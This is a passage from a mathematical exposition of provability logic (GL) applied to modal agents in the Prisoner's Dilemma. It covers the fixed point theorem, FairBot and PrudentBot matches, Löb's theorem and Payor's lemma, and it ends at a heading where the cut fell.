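We have determined the value of p at each world, but the solution might still be a pattern that no formula of GL can express. Van Benthem gives an example of this with a different operator, due to Dick de Jongh. It replaces the box with MOST, where MOST φ is true at a world if φ is true at more than half of the worlds it sees, and considers p ↔ MOST ¬p on the chain. World 0 sees nothing, so p is false there. World 1 sees only world 0, where p is false, so p is true at world 1. World 2 sees both, and p is false at only one of them, which isn't more than half, so p is false at world 2. Continuing in this way makes p true at exactly the odd-numbered worlds. This solution is unique, but no formula built from MOST and the usual connectives is true at exactly those worlds.

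For the box, a formula always exists. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved this independently in the mid-1970s, and Japaridze and de Jongh (1998), in *The Logic of Provability*, credit Claudio Bernardi with the first proof of uniqueness. If A(p) is modalized in p:

- **Existence.** There is a formula H that does not contain p, and contains no letters that are not in A(p), such that GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H).
- **Uniqueness.** If GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H) and GL ⊢ K ↔ A(K), then GL ⊢ H ↔ K.

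H is called a fixed point of A(p). Uniqueness follows from a stronger theorem, in which ⊡X abbreviates X ∧ □X:

GL ⊢ [⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ ⊡(q ↔ A(q))] → (p ↔ q)

Here q is a letter that does not occur in A(p). Under the premises, both equations hold at the current world and at every world it sees, which is enough for the argument about two assignments. Without the boxed part of the premises, the theorem would fail for the same reason that 0 = 1 does not solve p ↔ □p.

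FairBot's sentences belong to arithmetic and contain code numbers that GL cannot express, so we still need to show uniqueness for PA. Barasz and colleagues derive it as follows. Suppose PA proves the equation for two sentences, ψ and ψ′. By the first derivability condition, PA also proves that both equations are provable. PA therefore proves both premises of the stronger theorem, with ψ and ψ′ in place of p and q, so it proves ψ ↔ ψ′. The argument doesn't assume that PA is consistent or sound.

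### Finding the solution

Most proofs of existence include a method for finding H. Van Benthem's proof adapts one by Reidhaar-Olson (1990), in *A new proof of the fixed-point theorem of provability logic*, and its method has three steps:

1. Write A(p) so that p occurs only in the boxed parts □D₁(p), ..., □Dₖ(p), none of which lies inside another.
2. For each i, replace □Dᵢ(p) with ⊤. This leaves an equation with only k − 1 parts that contain p. Solve it by the same method, and call the solution Hᵢ. An equation whose right-hand side no longer contains p is already solved.
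3. Go back to A(p) and, for each i, put Hᵢ in place of p inside □Dᵢ(p). The result is H.

The formula p ↔ ¬□p has only one box. Replacing □p with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥, so H₁ is ⊥ and H is ¬□⊥. For p ↔ □p, H₁ is ⊤ and H is □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤. Both answers match the table of values.

A longer example has two boxes and a second letter q:

p ↔ [□(p → q) → □¬p]

Replacing □(p → q) with ⊤ leaves p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □⊥. This is H₁. Replacing □¬p with ⊤ instead makes the whole right-hand side true, so H₂ is ⊤. Now put □⊥ for p in the first box and ⊤ for p in the second. The second box becomes □¬⊤, or □⊥, and the solution is

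□(□⊥ → q) → □⊥.

We can check this formula in two cases. If q is ⊤, the original equation reduces to p ↔ □¬p, and the formula reduces to □⊥, which is the solution of that equation. If q is ⊥, then p → q is equivalent to ¬p, so the right-hand side of the original equation is always true. The formula becomes □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, which is also always true because it is an instance of Löb's axiom.

We can replace a box with ⊤, solve the resulting equation, and still get the right answer because a box that is true at a world is also true at every world visible from there. Let p have the values that the original equation gives it. We need to show that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) and □Dᵢ(p) agree at every world w.

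Suppose first that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at w. By transitivity, it is also true at every world w sees. At all these worlds, replacing the box with ⊤ makes no difference, so Hᵢ satisfies the original equation there. By uniqueness, Hᵢ agrees with p at these worlds, so □Dᵢ(p) is true at w.

Suppose instead that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is false at w. We follow a path from w through worlds where it is false until we reach a world v, possibly w itself, where it is false but is true at every world v sees. As before, Hᵢ agrees with p at every world v sees, so □Dᵢ(p) is false at v, and v sees a world where Dᵢ(p) is false. Since w sees that world too, □Dᵢ(p) is false at w.

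So we can replace each □Dᵢ(p) in the original equation with □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) without changing any values. This makes H equivalent to p at every world, so H ↔ A(H) holds in every model and is a theorem of GL. MOST lacks the property this proof relies on, since a majority at one world need not remain a majority at the worlds accessible from it.

H lets us describe the solution without self-reference. For example, the Gödel sentence, which PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability, is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. Japaridze and de Jongh conclude from this that purely propositional modal equations don't produce self-referential sentences with essentially new properties, except for Gödel's sentence itself.

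They also describe a less direct way to prove that a solution exists, which bears on whether an equation can count as a definition. An equation defines p implicitly if it leaves p only one possible value in each situation. By Beth's definability theorem, which holds for GL, anything defined implicitly can also be defined explicitly. The uniqueness theorem shows that a boxed equation defines p implicitly, so some formula H defines p explicitly.

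The result depends on Löb's axiom. The logic K4 has the distribution axiom and □A → □□A but not Löb's axiom. If we add the requirement that every boxed equation has a solution, Löb's axiom follows, as Litak and Visser explain in *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019). *Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (Kumasaka and Kurahashi, 2026) describes abstract examples of weaker notions of provability with two Gödel sentences or none.

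The theorem also covers only propositional formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the straightforward quantified version of GL lacks the fixed-point property. The theorem therefore does not cover a bot whose rule quantifies over other agents, such as one that checks whether its opponent is unexploitable. Barasz and colleagues list studying such bots as an open problem.

### Several equations at once

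A match between two bots usually gives two equations, one for each player's action. The fixed point theorem extends to any finite number of equations. Suppose p₁, ..., pₙ have equations pᵢ ↔ Aᵢ(p₁, ..., pₙ), and all these letters occur only inside boxes on the right-hand sides. Then there are formulas H₁, ..., Hₙ, containing none of these letters, such that GL proves Hᵢ ↔ Aᵢ(H₁, ..., Hₙ) for every i. These formulas are unique up to provable equivalence.

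We can find the solutions by elimination, as in school algebra. We solve the equation for p₁ while treating the other letters as given, substitute the result into the remaining equations, and repeat until one letter is left. We then work backwards to obtain the others. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026) points out that this is an instance of Bekić's theorem, which shows that solving single equations is enough to solve several together.

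Take these two equations:

- p ↔ □q
- q ↔ ¬□p

They could describe FairBot and an opponent that cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. The first equation already expresses p in terms of q. Substituting it into the second gives q ↔ ¬□□q. Replacing the outer box with ⊤ gives ⊥, so the solution for q is ¬□□⊥. The solution for p is then □¬□□⊥. We can simplify it by working out both letters on the chain:

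| World | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | true |

Since p is true only at world 0, it is equivalent to □⊥. The table also confirms that q is ¬□□⊥, the axiom that PA+2 adds to PA+1.

*Cyclic Henkin Logic* (Visser, 2021) gives a weaker condition that allows some letters to occur outside every box. Suppose we draw an arrow from one letter to another whenever the second occurs outside every box in the first letter's equation. If the arrows do not form a loop, the system has a unique solution. For example, the equations p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬p have one arrow, from q to p, and no loop. At each world, we can work out p from the values of q at the worlds accessible from it, and then q from p. But the equations p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p have arrows in both directions and contradict each other. Bots can therefore refer to each other's actions directly,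 as long as every circle of references passes through a box.

### Can the equations cause a contradiction?

The doubter who asked for a proof in GL also wondered whether adding FairBot's rule to GL would make it inconsistent. GL on its own is consistent, which we can prove using a model with one world that sees nothing. Every formula of the form □A is true at that world. The distribution axiom and Löb's axiom are therefore true there, since the final consequent of each is a boxed formula. Tautologies are true at every world. The rule that derives B from A and A → B preserves truth, and the rule that derives □A from A yields only boxed formulas, which are all true at this world. So every theorem of GL is true there. Since ⊥ is false there, GL does not prove ⊥.

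This proof requires no trust in PA, and it doesn't show whether PA is consistent. In fact, □⊥ is true in the one-world model. GL would be consistent even if PA were inconsistent.

Now add new letters p₁, ..., pₙ to GL for the actions of some bots, with their boxed equations as extra axioms. The new axioms concern only these letters, unlike the axiom pattern that makes GL inconsistent. Suppose that the enlarged logic proves a formula C that contains none of the new letters. Go through the proof and replace every pᵢ with the fixed point Hᵢ:

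- A tautology is still a tautology, and an instance of a GL axiom is still an instance of that axiom.
- Each step that used one of GL's two rules still follows that rule.
- The extra axiom pᵢ ↔ Aᵢ(p₁, ..., pₙ) becomes Hᵢ ↔ Aᵢ(H₁, ..., Hₙ), which GL already proves.
- C stays the same, because it contains none of the letters we replaced.

Inserting GL's own proofs of the former extra axioms gives a proof of C in plain GL. The equations are therefore conservative, and in particular they do not let us prove ⊥. They are also eliminable, because the enlarged logic proves pᵢ ↔ Hᵢ by the uniqueness theorem. The equation p ↔ p is conservative but not eliminable, since it does not determine p. Because everything follows from p ↔ ¬p, that equation is not conservative.

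Visser obtains a related result by building the circularity into the formulas. He treats formulas as diagrams that may contain loops, as long as every loop passes through a box, and shows that GL with such formulas is synonymous with ordinary GL. This means we can translate each system into the other and back without losing anything.

The argument for conservativity also works for infinitely many bots, including every possible opponent of FairBot, provided that the equations for any finite number of them meet the condition on boxes. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the extra axioms. We solve those equations, treating the letters for any other bots in them as ordinary letters, and make the same replacements as before. A proof of a contradiction would also use only finitely many equations, so the fixed points rule it out.

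## Does every match between modal bots have a definite outcome?

In one sense, every match has a definite outcome, because an agent's action depends on whether a sentence of arithmetic is true, and every such sentence is either true or false. But no general method can determine which. Barasz and colleagues describe a class of bots, the modal agents, for which a method exists. A match between two modal agents always produces boxed equations, which have exactly one solution that we can calculate. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not.

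### Modal agents and rank

From here on, [X(Z)] is short for [X(Z) = C], the sentence "X cooperates with Z". An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, ..., Yₙ of rank lower than k, and a fully modalized formula φ(p, q₁, ..., qₙ), such that for every agent Z

PA ⊢ [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], ..., [Z(Yₙ)]).

The letter p stands for what the opponent does to X, and the letters q₁, ..., qₙ stand for what the opponent does to the third parties that X consults. Six bots show how this works:

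| Bot | Formula φ | Third party | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | none | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | none | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | none | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | DefectBot | 1 |
| TrollBot | □q | DefectBot | 1 |
| JustBot | □q | FairBot | 1 |

PrudentBot runs its second test in PA+1, which proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from ¬□⊥. This is why the second half of the formula has ¬□⊥ inside the box. TrollBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with DefectBot.

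In a fully modalized formula, every variable lies inside a box. The formulas ⊤ and ⊥ qualify because they have no variables. Without this condition, some matches would have no solution or more than one, as with the bot M from the first section, whose formula would be just p, with no box.

The boxes are also needed for the bot to exist. Suppose X had the formula q, with DefectBot as its third party, so that X cooperated with Z exactly when Z cooperates with DefectBot. For any sentence S, there is an agent that ignores its input and cooperates exactly when S is true. X would cooperate with this agent exactly when S is true, so we could use X to define truth for all of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. If the formula is □q instead, X only has to express that PA proves that Z cooperates with DefectBot. The diagonal lemma then guarantees that X exists, as it does for any fully modalized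 formula and any choice of third parties.

Rank ensures that working out one match never requires working out an endless series of others. To work out how PrudentBot treats Y, we first have to work out how Y treats DefectBot, which is a different match. In general, a match between X and Y may depend on matches between X and Y's third parties and between Y and X's third parties. Each of these matches replaces X or Y with a bot of lower rank, so the sum of the two ranks is smaller. This sum cannot decrease forever, so we eventually reach matches that involve no third parties.

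This rule is stricter than it has to be. Suppose that A cooperates with Z when PA proves that Z cooperates with B, and B cooperates with Z when PA proves that Z cooperates with A. Neither bot has a rank, since each would have to rank below the other. But their matches give only four equations:

- [A(A)] ↔ □[A(B)]
- [A(B)] ↔ □[B(B)]
- [B(B)] ↔ □[B(A)]
- [B(A)] ↔ □[A(A)]

Every letter on the right is inside a box, so the fixed point theorem for several equations gives exactly one solution, in which everyone cooperates. The same reasoning covers any finite group of bots that consult only each other. Ranks add a simple order in which to solve the matches and exclude bots whose consultations involve infinitely many others.

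### From GL to Peano Arithmetic

We solve the equations in GL, but the bots are formulas of arithmetic. Sevilla Molina's *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL* calls a translation of a modal formula into arithmetic a "realization". The arithmetical soundness of GL connects GL to arithmetic because it guarantees that PA proves every realization of a GL theorem.

To see why, take a proof in GL and translate it line by line:

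- A tautology becomes a tautology in the language of arithmetic, which PA proves.
- The distribution axiom becomes the second derivability condition.
- Löb's axiom becomes a version of Löb's theorem stated inside arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Löb showed that PA proves this version.
- The rule that derives B from A and A → B is also a rule of PA.
- The rule that derives □A from A becomes the first derivability condition.

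So PA proves every line of the translation, including the last.

We also need to replace sentences with equivalent ones, even inside a box. If PA proves ψ ↔ ψ′, then by the first two derivability conditions it also proves □ψ ↔ □ψ′, and replacing ψ with ψ′ in a longer modal formula likewise gives a provably equivalent formula. The equivalence has to be provable, not just true. For example, if PA is consistent, then ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, but □⊤ is true and □¬□⊥ is false, because PA does not prove its own consistency.

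### What a bot's formula determines

The definition of a modal agent lets a bot's rule mention only what its opponent does. Barasz and colleagues prove that letting the rule also mention the bot's own action, or what the third parties do to the opponent, yields no new bots. Suppose the rule for [X(Z)] mentions [X(Z)] itself, but only inside boxes. We first replace the actions of the third parties with the formulas that describe them, then treat X's own action as the unknown p and solve for it. The solution doesn't contain p, and its remaining variables are still inside boxes, because the method of solving changes the formula only inside boxes. By uniqueness in PA, [X(Z)] is provably equivalent to this solution, so X is a modal agent.

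Slepnev's precursor of FairBot is a good example. Without the limit on proof length, it cooperates when PA proves that both players act alike:

p ↔ □(p ↔ q)

Here p is the bot's own action and q is its opponent's. To solve for p, we first replace the whole boxed formula with ⊤, so p becomes ⊤. We then substitute ⊤ for p inside the original box. This gives □(⊤ ↔ q), which simplifies to □q. This is FairBot's formula, so the two bots' conditions are equivalent.

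The main theorem is about matches. Let X and Y be modal agents with formulas φ_X and φ_Y. Their rules give

- [X(Y)] ↔ φ_X([Y(X)], ...)
- [Y(X)] ↔ φ_Y([X(Y)], ...),

where the dots stand for matches that involve third parties. These have a lower total rank, so we can assume that we have already solved them and put the solutions in place of the dots. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves one equation with one unknown, [X(Y)], and every occurrence of the unknown is inside a box. The fixed point theorem gives a solution H with no letters left in it. PA proves that H satisfies the equation and that [X(Y)] satisfies it too, so by uniqueness

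PA ⊢ [X(Y)] ↔ H.

H depends only on the formulas of the two bots and of the bots they consult. The programming language and the system of code numbers don't affect it. Two FairBots written in different ways therefore get the same result as two identical copies, so FairBot avoids CliqueBot's weakness.

A modal agent also takes the same action against any two opponents that are behaviorally equivalent. Barasz and colleagues define this to mean that, for every agent Z, PA proves that the two opponents take the same action against Z. The modal agent treats them the same because each sentence about one opponent in its rule is provably equivalent to the corresponding sentence about the other.

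It follows that CliqueBot is not a modal agent. If we add the redundant clause "and 0 = 0" to CliqueBot's formula, without changing the code number inside it, we get a formula that has a different code number but behaves the same way. CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the altered copy, whereas a modal agent would have to treat them the same.

### PrudentBot's matches

On the chain of worlds from the previous section, PrudentBot's rule has a simple reading. PrudentBot cooperates at world n if two conditions hold:

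- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot at every world below n.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot at every world below n, except possibly world 0.

The exception for world 0 comes from the ¬□⊥ inside the second box. Since □⊥ is true at world 0, the statement ¬□⊥ → ¬q is true there whatever the opponent does.

When PrudentBot plays DefectBot, the first half of PrudentBot's rule becomes □⊥ because DefectBot never cooperates. The second half is always true because DefectBot defects against itself. The solution is therefore □⊥.

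Against CooperateBot, the first half is □⊤, which is always true. But CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so the second half becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). Since ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, the solution is □□⊥.

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, the second half of PrudentBot's rule depends on FairBot's action against DefectBot, which is □⊥. That half becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is always true, so each program cooperates exactly when the other provably cooperates with it. The resulting equations, p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p, have the solution ⊤ for both letters, so both programs cooperate.

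When PrudentBot plays itself, the second half is again always true, because its action against DefectBot is also □⊥. The equation is then p ↔ □p, as for FairBot against itself, and the solution is ⊤.

The chain gives these values for PrudentBot's action:

| World | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
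| 1 | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | true |

PrudentBot can treat FairBot and CooperateBot differently only because it checks what they do against a third party, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent of rank 0 provably cooperates with FairBot, it also provably cooperates with CooperateBot. Suppose X has the formula φ(p) and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. The value of p in X's rule is therefore ⊤, as it is when X plays CooperateBot, so X takes the same action in both matches.

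The same method gives the results for TrollBot. In this table, each entry describes the action of the bot on the left:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | ⊤ | □⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ | □□□⊥ |
| PrudentBot | □□⊥ | □⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ | □□□⊥ |
| TrollBot | ⊤ | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□⊥ | □□⊥ |

Arbital's *Modal combat* leaves TrollBot's match against itself as an exercise. TrollBot cooperates with itself if PA proves that TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot. Its action against DefectBot is □⊥, so its action against itself is □□⊥. We will see that this means it defects.

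PrudentBot does worse than FairBot against some opponents, although Arbital also states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. Consider a bot that cooperates with X when PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot passes this test, so the two cooperate and FairBot scores 2. PrudentBot fails it, so both players defect and PrudentBot scores 1. Barasz and colleagues state more generally that if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

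### From the chain to the actual outcome

The theorem on matches gives a formula such as □□⊥, but a player has to cooperate or defect. To find the player's move, we need to know whether the formula is true of the natural numbers.

If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, then it doesn't prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. PA therefore doesn't prove □⊥ either, so □□⊥ is false, and likewise every formula □ⁿ⊥. Each solution is equivalent to a combination of finitely many such formulas, so we can find its truth value by treating them all as false. On the chain, □ⁿ⊥ is false from world n onwards, so every formula in the combination is false at a high enough world. The value that the chain settles on is therefore the actual outcome. For example, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot, and cooperates with FairBot and itself.

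PA can't always prove the outcome. If it proved that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, it would also prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency. But a slightly stronger system can prove the outcome. Suppose H is true at every world from N onwards. Then ¬□ᴺ⊥ → H holds at every world, because ¬□ᴺ⊥ is false below world N. The implication is therefore a theorem of GL, so PA proves it. PA+N also proves ¬□ᴺ⊥, so it proves H. If H is instead false at every world from N onwards, PA+N proves ¬H in the same way. PA+1 therefore proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 proves that it defects against CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues note in a footnote that, for each pair of bots in their paper, some PA+n settles what they do.

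No single PA+n settles every match. Barasz and colleagues define a family of bots called WaitFairBot, one for each number K, with the rule

[WFB_K(X)] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB_K)]).

Against CooperateBot, the second half of this rule is always true, so the bot cooperates exactly when ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is true. If PA is sound, the bot cooperates. PA+(K+1) proves that it does, but PA+K does not, because ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ expresses the consistency of PA+K.

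A bot can also cooperate even though PA can't prove that it does, and then FairBot defects against it. One example is the opponent from the previous section that cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot's action in that match was □⊥ and the opponent's was ¬□□⊥, so FairBot defects and the opponent cooperates.

### Why PrudentBot's second test uses PA+1

It would be simpler to run both of PrudentBot's tests in PA. The rule of this simpler bot, which we can call PB′, is

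[PB′(X)] ↔ □[X(PB′)] ∧ □¬[X(DB)].

Against FairBot, the second test now requires a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot's action in that match is □⊥, so the test becomes □¬□⊥, which says that PA proves its own consistency. Since ¬□⊥ is the solution of p ↔ ¬□p, □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥. The rule for PB′ against FairBot then simplifies to □⊥, because □⊥ implies that PA proves everything, including that FairBot cooperates. FairBot's action is □□⊥. Both formulas are false if PA is sound, so both bots defect. Barasz and colleagues warn that PrudentBot no longer cooperates with itself if the second test uses the same system as the first. This calculation shows that it no longer cooperates with FairBot either.

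PB′ defects against every modal agent. For PB′ to cooperate at any world above 0, its opponent must, at world 0, cooperate with PB′ and defect against DefectBot. But every boxed formula is true at world 0, so a modal agent's action there is the same against all opponents. No modal agent can therefore pass both tests, and PB′ has the solution □⊥ against all of them. The original PrudentBot avoids this because its second test assumes that PA is consistent, which excludes world 0.

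PrudentBot's second test can also use a stronger system than PA+1. Suppose the opponent has the formula □□p, so it cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the other player cooperates with it. Its action against DefectBot is □□⊥, which is still true at world 1. The opponent therefore fails PrudentBot's second test, and the two defect against each other. If PrudentBot uses PA+2 instead, its second test also excludes world 1, and they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that using a higher PA+n lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe. The first test doesn't change, so PrudentBot still cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

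### Computing a match

We can calculate mechanically what X and Y do to each other. First, we list their match, the matches with third parties that it depends on, the matches that those depend on, and so on. We write down the equation for each player's action in each match, then work out all the actions together, world by world, as in the previous section. A formula □D is true at world n + 1 exactly when both □D and D are true at world n. Once none of the boxed formulas changes from one world to the next, the actions at that world are the outcome.

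Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, two of the paper's authors, wrote a program that calculates the results of matches, and the team used it to check the paper's results. LaVictoire and colleagues report that the program is in Haskell and runs efficiently. *A primer on provability logic* contrasts this with the general problem of deciding whether a formula is a theorem of GL, which is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. The general problem includes formulas with free letters, which may require searching through branching models. But in a match between two modal agents, the equations determine every letter, so a single chain is enough.

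The theorem on matches supplies the proof that the doubter in the first section said such a program lacked. It shows that the program has exactly one answer to find, and that this answer is a fact about formulas of arithmetic, not just about the program's own rules.

The approach also works for games with more than two moves. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives an agent one fully modalized formula for each available move, and requires GL to prove that exactly one of them holds. Prisoner's Dilemma bots meet this requirement automatically, since a bot defects exactly when it doesn't cooperate.

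### Opponents outside the class

FairBot's rule applies to every opponent, but the method for calculating outcomes works only when both players are modal agents. Barasz and colleagues note that it is easy to write agents whose actions no PA+n can settle. Let PA+ω be the system that combines the axioms of every PA+n, and consider an agent that ignores its input and cooperates if and only if PA+ω is consistent. If PA is sound, this agent cooperates with everyone, but no PA+n can prove that it does. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects.

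Bots that quantify over agents are also outside the class, including the one from the previous section that checks whether its opponent is unexploitable. Such a rule is hard even to state in arithmetic. "Y is unexploitable" means that every agent Y cooperates with also cooperates with Y, and by Tarski's theorem no formula expresses "z cooperates with Y" for every agent z. If we restricted z to a class of agents for which arithmetic has such a formula, the diagonal lemma would give us the bot, but we still could not work out its matches on the chain.

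A modal agent that does well against other modal agents may still do badly against other programs. JustBot is behaviorally equivalent to FairBot, as the second section showed. Suppose that some modal agent X defected against JustBot while JustBot cooperated with X. Since modal agents treat behaviorally equivalent opponents alike, X would also defect against FairBot, and FairBot would cooperate with X. If PA is sound, this is impossible, so no modal agent can exploit JustBot. But the agent described earlier, which cooperates only with FairBot's exact code, does exploit JustBot. It is not a modal agent because it compares code numbers, as CliqueBot does.

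## Why do two FairBots cooperate instead of defecting?

When FairBot plays itself, its rule reduces to p ↔ □p. The calculation on the chain of worlds gave the solution ⊤, so both copies cooperate. Most people who meet the problem expect defection. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they posed the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the program would defect.

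Two FairBots cooperate because Löb's theorem shows that PA proves they both cooperate, which gives each copy the proof it needs. Mutual defection is a tempting prediction because it also seems to fit the rule, since both copies would defect if PA had no proof that either cooperates. Barasz and colleagues grant that either outcome seems philosophically consistent, but the existence of the proof rules out mutual defection.

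### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability. It states that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. In other words, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ.

The proof uses the three derivability conditions from the first section. Condition 1 turns a theorem φ into the theorem □φ, condition 2 distributes the box over an implication, and condition 3 is □φ → □□φ. Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Ψ for which PA ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ). In words, Ψ is "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". PA then proves each of these lines:

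1. Ψ → (□Ψ → φ), by the choice of Ψ.
2. □(Ψ → (□Ψ → φ)), from line 1 by condition 1.
3. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ), from line 2 by condition 2.
4. □(□Ψ → φ) → (□□Ψ → □φ), by condition 2.
5. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by condition 3.
7. □Ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □Ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. Ψ, from line 9 by the choice of Ψ.
11. □Ψ, from line 10 by condition 1.
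12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Ψ resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then φ", which seems to prove any φ. Using provability instead of truth prevents this. Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ, but they reach only □φ, and getting from □φ to φ requires the assumption in line 8.

### From the theorem to cooperation

Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves FairBot's rule, p ↔ □p, and therefore proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA also proves p. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA has such a proof, so the two FairBots cooperate.

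Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* opens with a simpler version of the problem, which has the same equation but no opponent. A program looks for a proof that it returns 1, returns 1 if it finds a proof, and otherwise returns 0. Slepnev concluded that the program returns 1.

Barasz and colleagues call it a tidy accident that the two players in this match are identical, and they also give a proof that doesn't depend on it. Take two FairBots written in different ways. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves:

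1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two bots' rules.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), by conditions 1 and 2, since A ∧ B implies A and also implies B.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The proof uses the fact that each FairBot cooperates if it has a proof that the other cooperates, but not the fact that it defects if it has no such proof.

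### Where the intuition goes wrong

Each FairBot's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. According to Critch and colleagues, people who predict defection most often picture a regress in which FairBot can cooperate only by proving that FairBot proves that FairBot proves, and so on. They reason that no finite proof could contain all of that.

FairBot needs a proof of p before it cooperates, but PA can prove p without already having a proof of it. PA can prove □p → p from FairBot's code alone, without first establishing whether □p is true. Löb's argument then starts from a different sentence, Ψ, which is only the conditional that if PA proves Ψ, then FairBot cooperates. With p in place of φ, lines 1 to 10 are a complete, finite proof of Ψ. PA can check those ten lines, which gives □Ψ, and p follows. The proof of Ψ comes before the proof of p and doesn't require either player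 to cooperate.

Mutual cooperation is the only possible outcome. Mutual defection would require that PA have no proof of p, but Löb's theorem shows that p follows from PA's axioms.

The same argument would work for defection if PA could prove □¬p → ¬p, or "if PA proves that FairBot defects, then FairBot defects". But a proof that FairBot defects doesn't make it defect. FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that it cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would prove both that it cooperates and that it defects. The implication therefore depends on PA being consistent, which PA cannot prove.

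### Payor's lemma

The sentence Ψ is hard to interpret as anything the players might be thinking about. James Payor found a way to do without it, which Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Payor's lemma states that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. PA proves each line as follows:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
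3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by condition 1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The lemma's assumption is that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy.

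By Critch's count, Payor's Lemma shortens a proof of group cooperation from about 18 lines to about 6. The lemma's own proof needs neither condition 3 nor an auxiliary sentence, partly because the lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does. Line 4 derives the theorem's assumption from the lemma's. The self-reference has moved into x, and we still need the diagonal lemma to build bots whose actions satisfy Payor's assumption.

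The corresponding version of FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent would cooperate given a proof of its own cooperation. If A is "this bot cooperates" and B is "its opponent cooperates", the rule is

A ↔ □(□A → B).

Suppose the opponent follows the same rule with the roles reversed, B ↔ □(□B → A). Since B implies □A → B, PA proves □B → □(□A → B), and so □B → A. In the same way, PA proves □A → B. By condition 1 it then proves □(□A → B), which is what the first bot requires, so PA proves A. The same steps give B.

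*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) makes the argument with a diagram of worlds. Suppose A is false at some world. By the first rule, that world sees a second world where □A is true and B is false. By the second rule, the second world sees a third where A is false. But □A is true at the second world, so A must also be true at the third, which is a contradiction. It appears two steps from the starting world, compared with four in the post's analysis of the original FairBot.

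A reader of Critch's first post worried that a bot might cooperate only because an implication is vacuously true. In logic, □A → B is true whenever □A is false, so a bot might prove that no proof of its cooperation exists, conclude that the implication holds, and cooperate. This can't happen if PA is consistent, because a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency. Proving that some sentence is unprovable would do exactly that, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

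### Is there only one FairBot?

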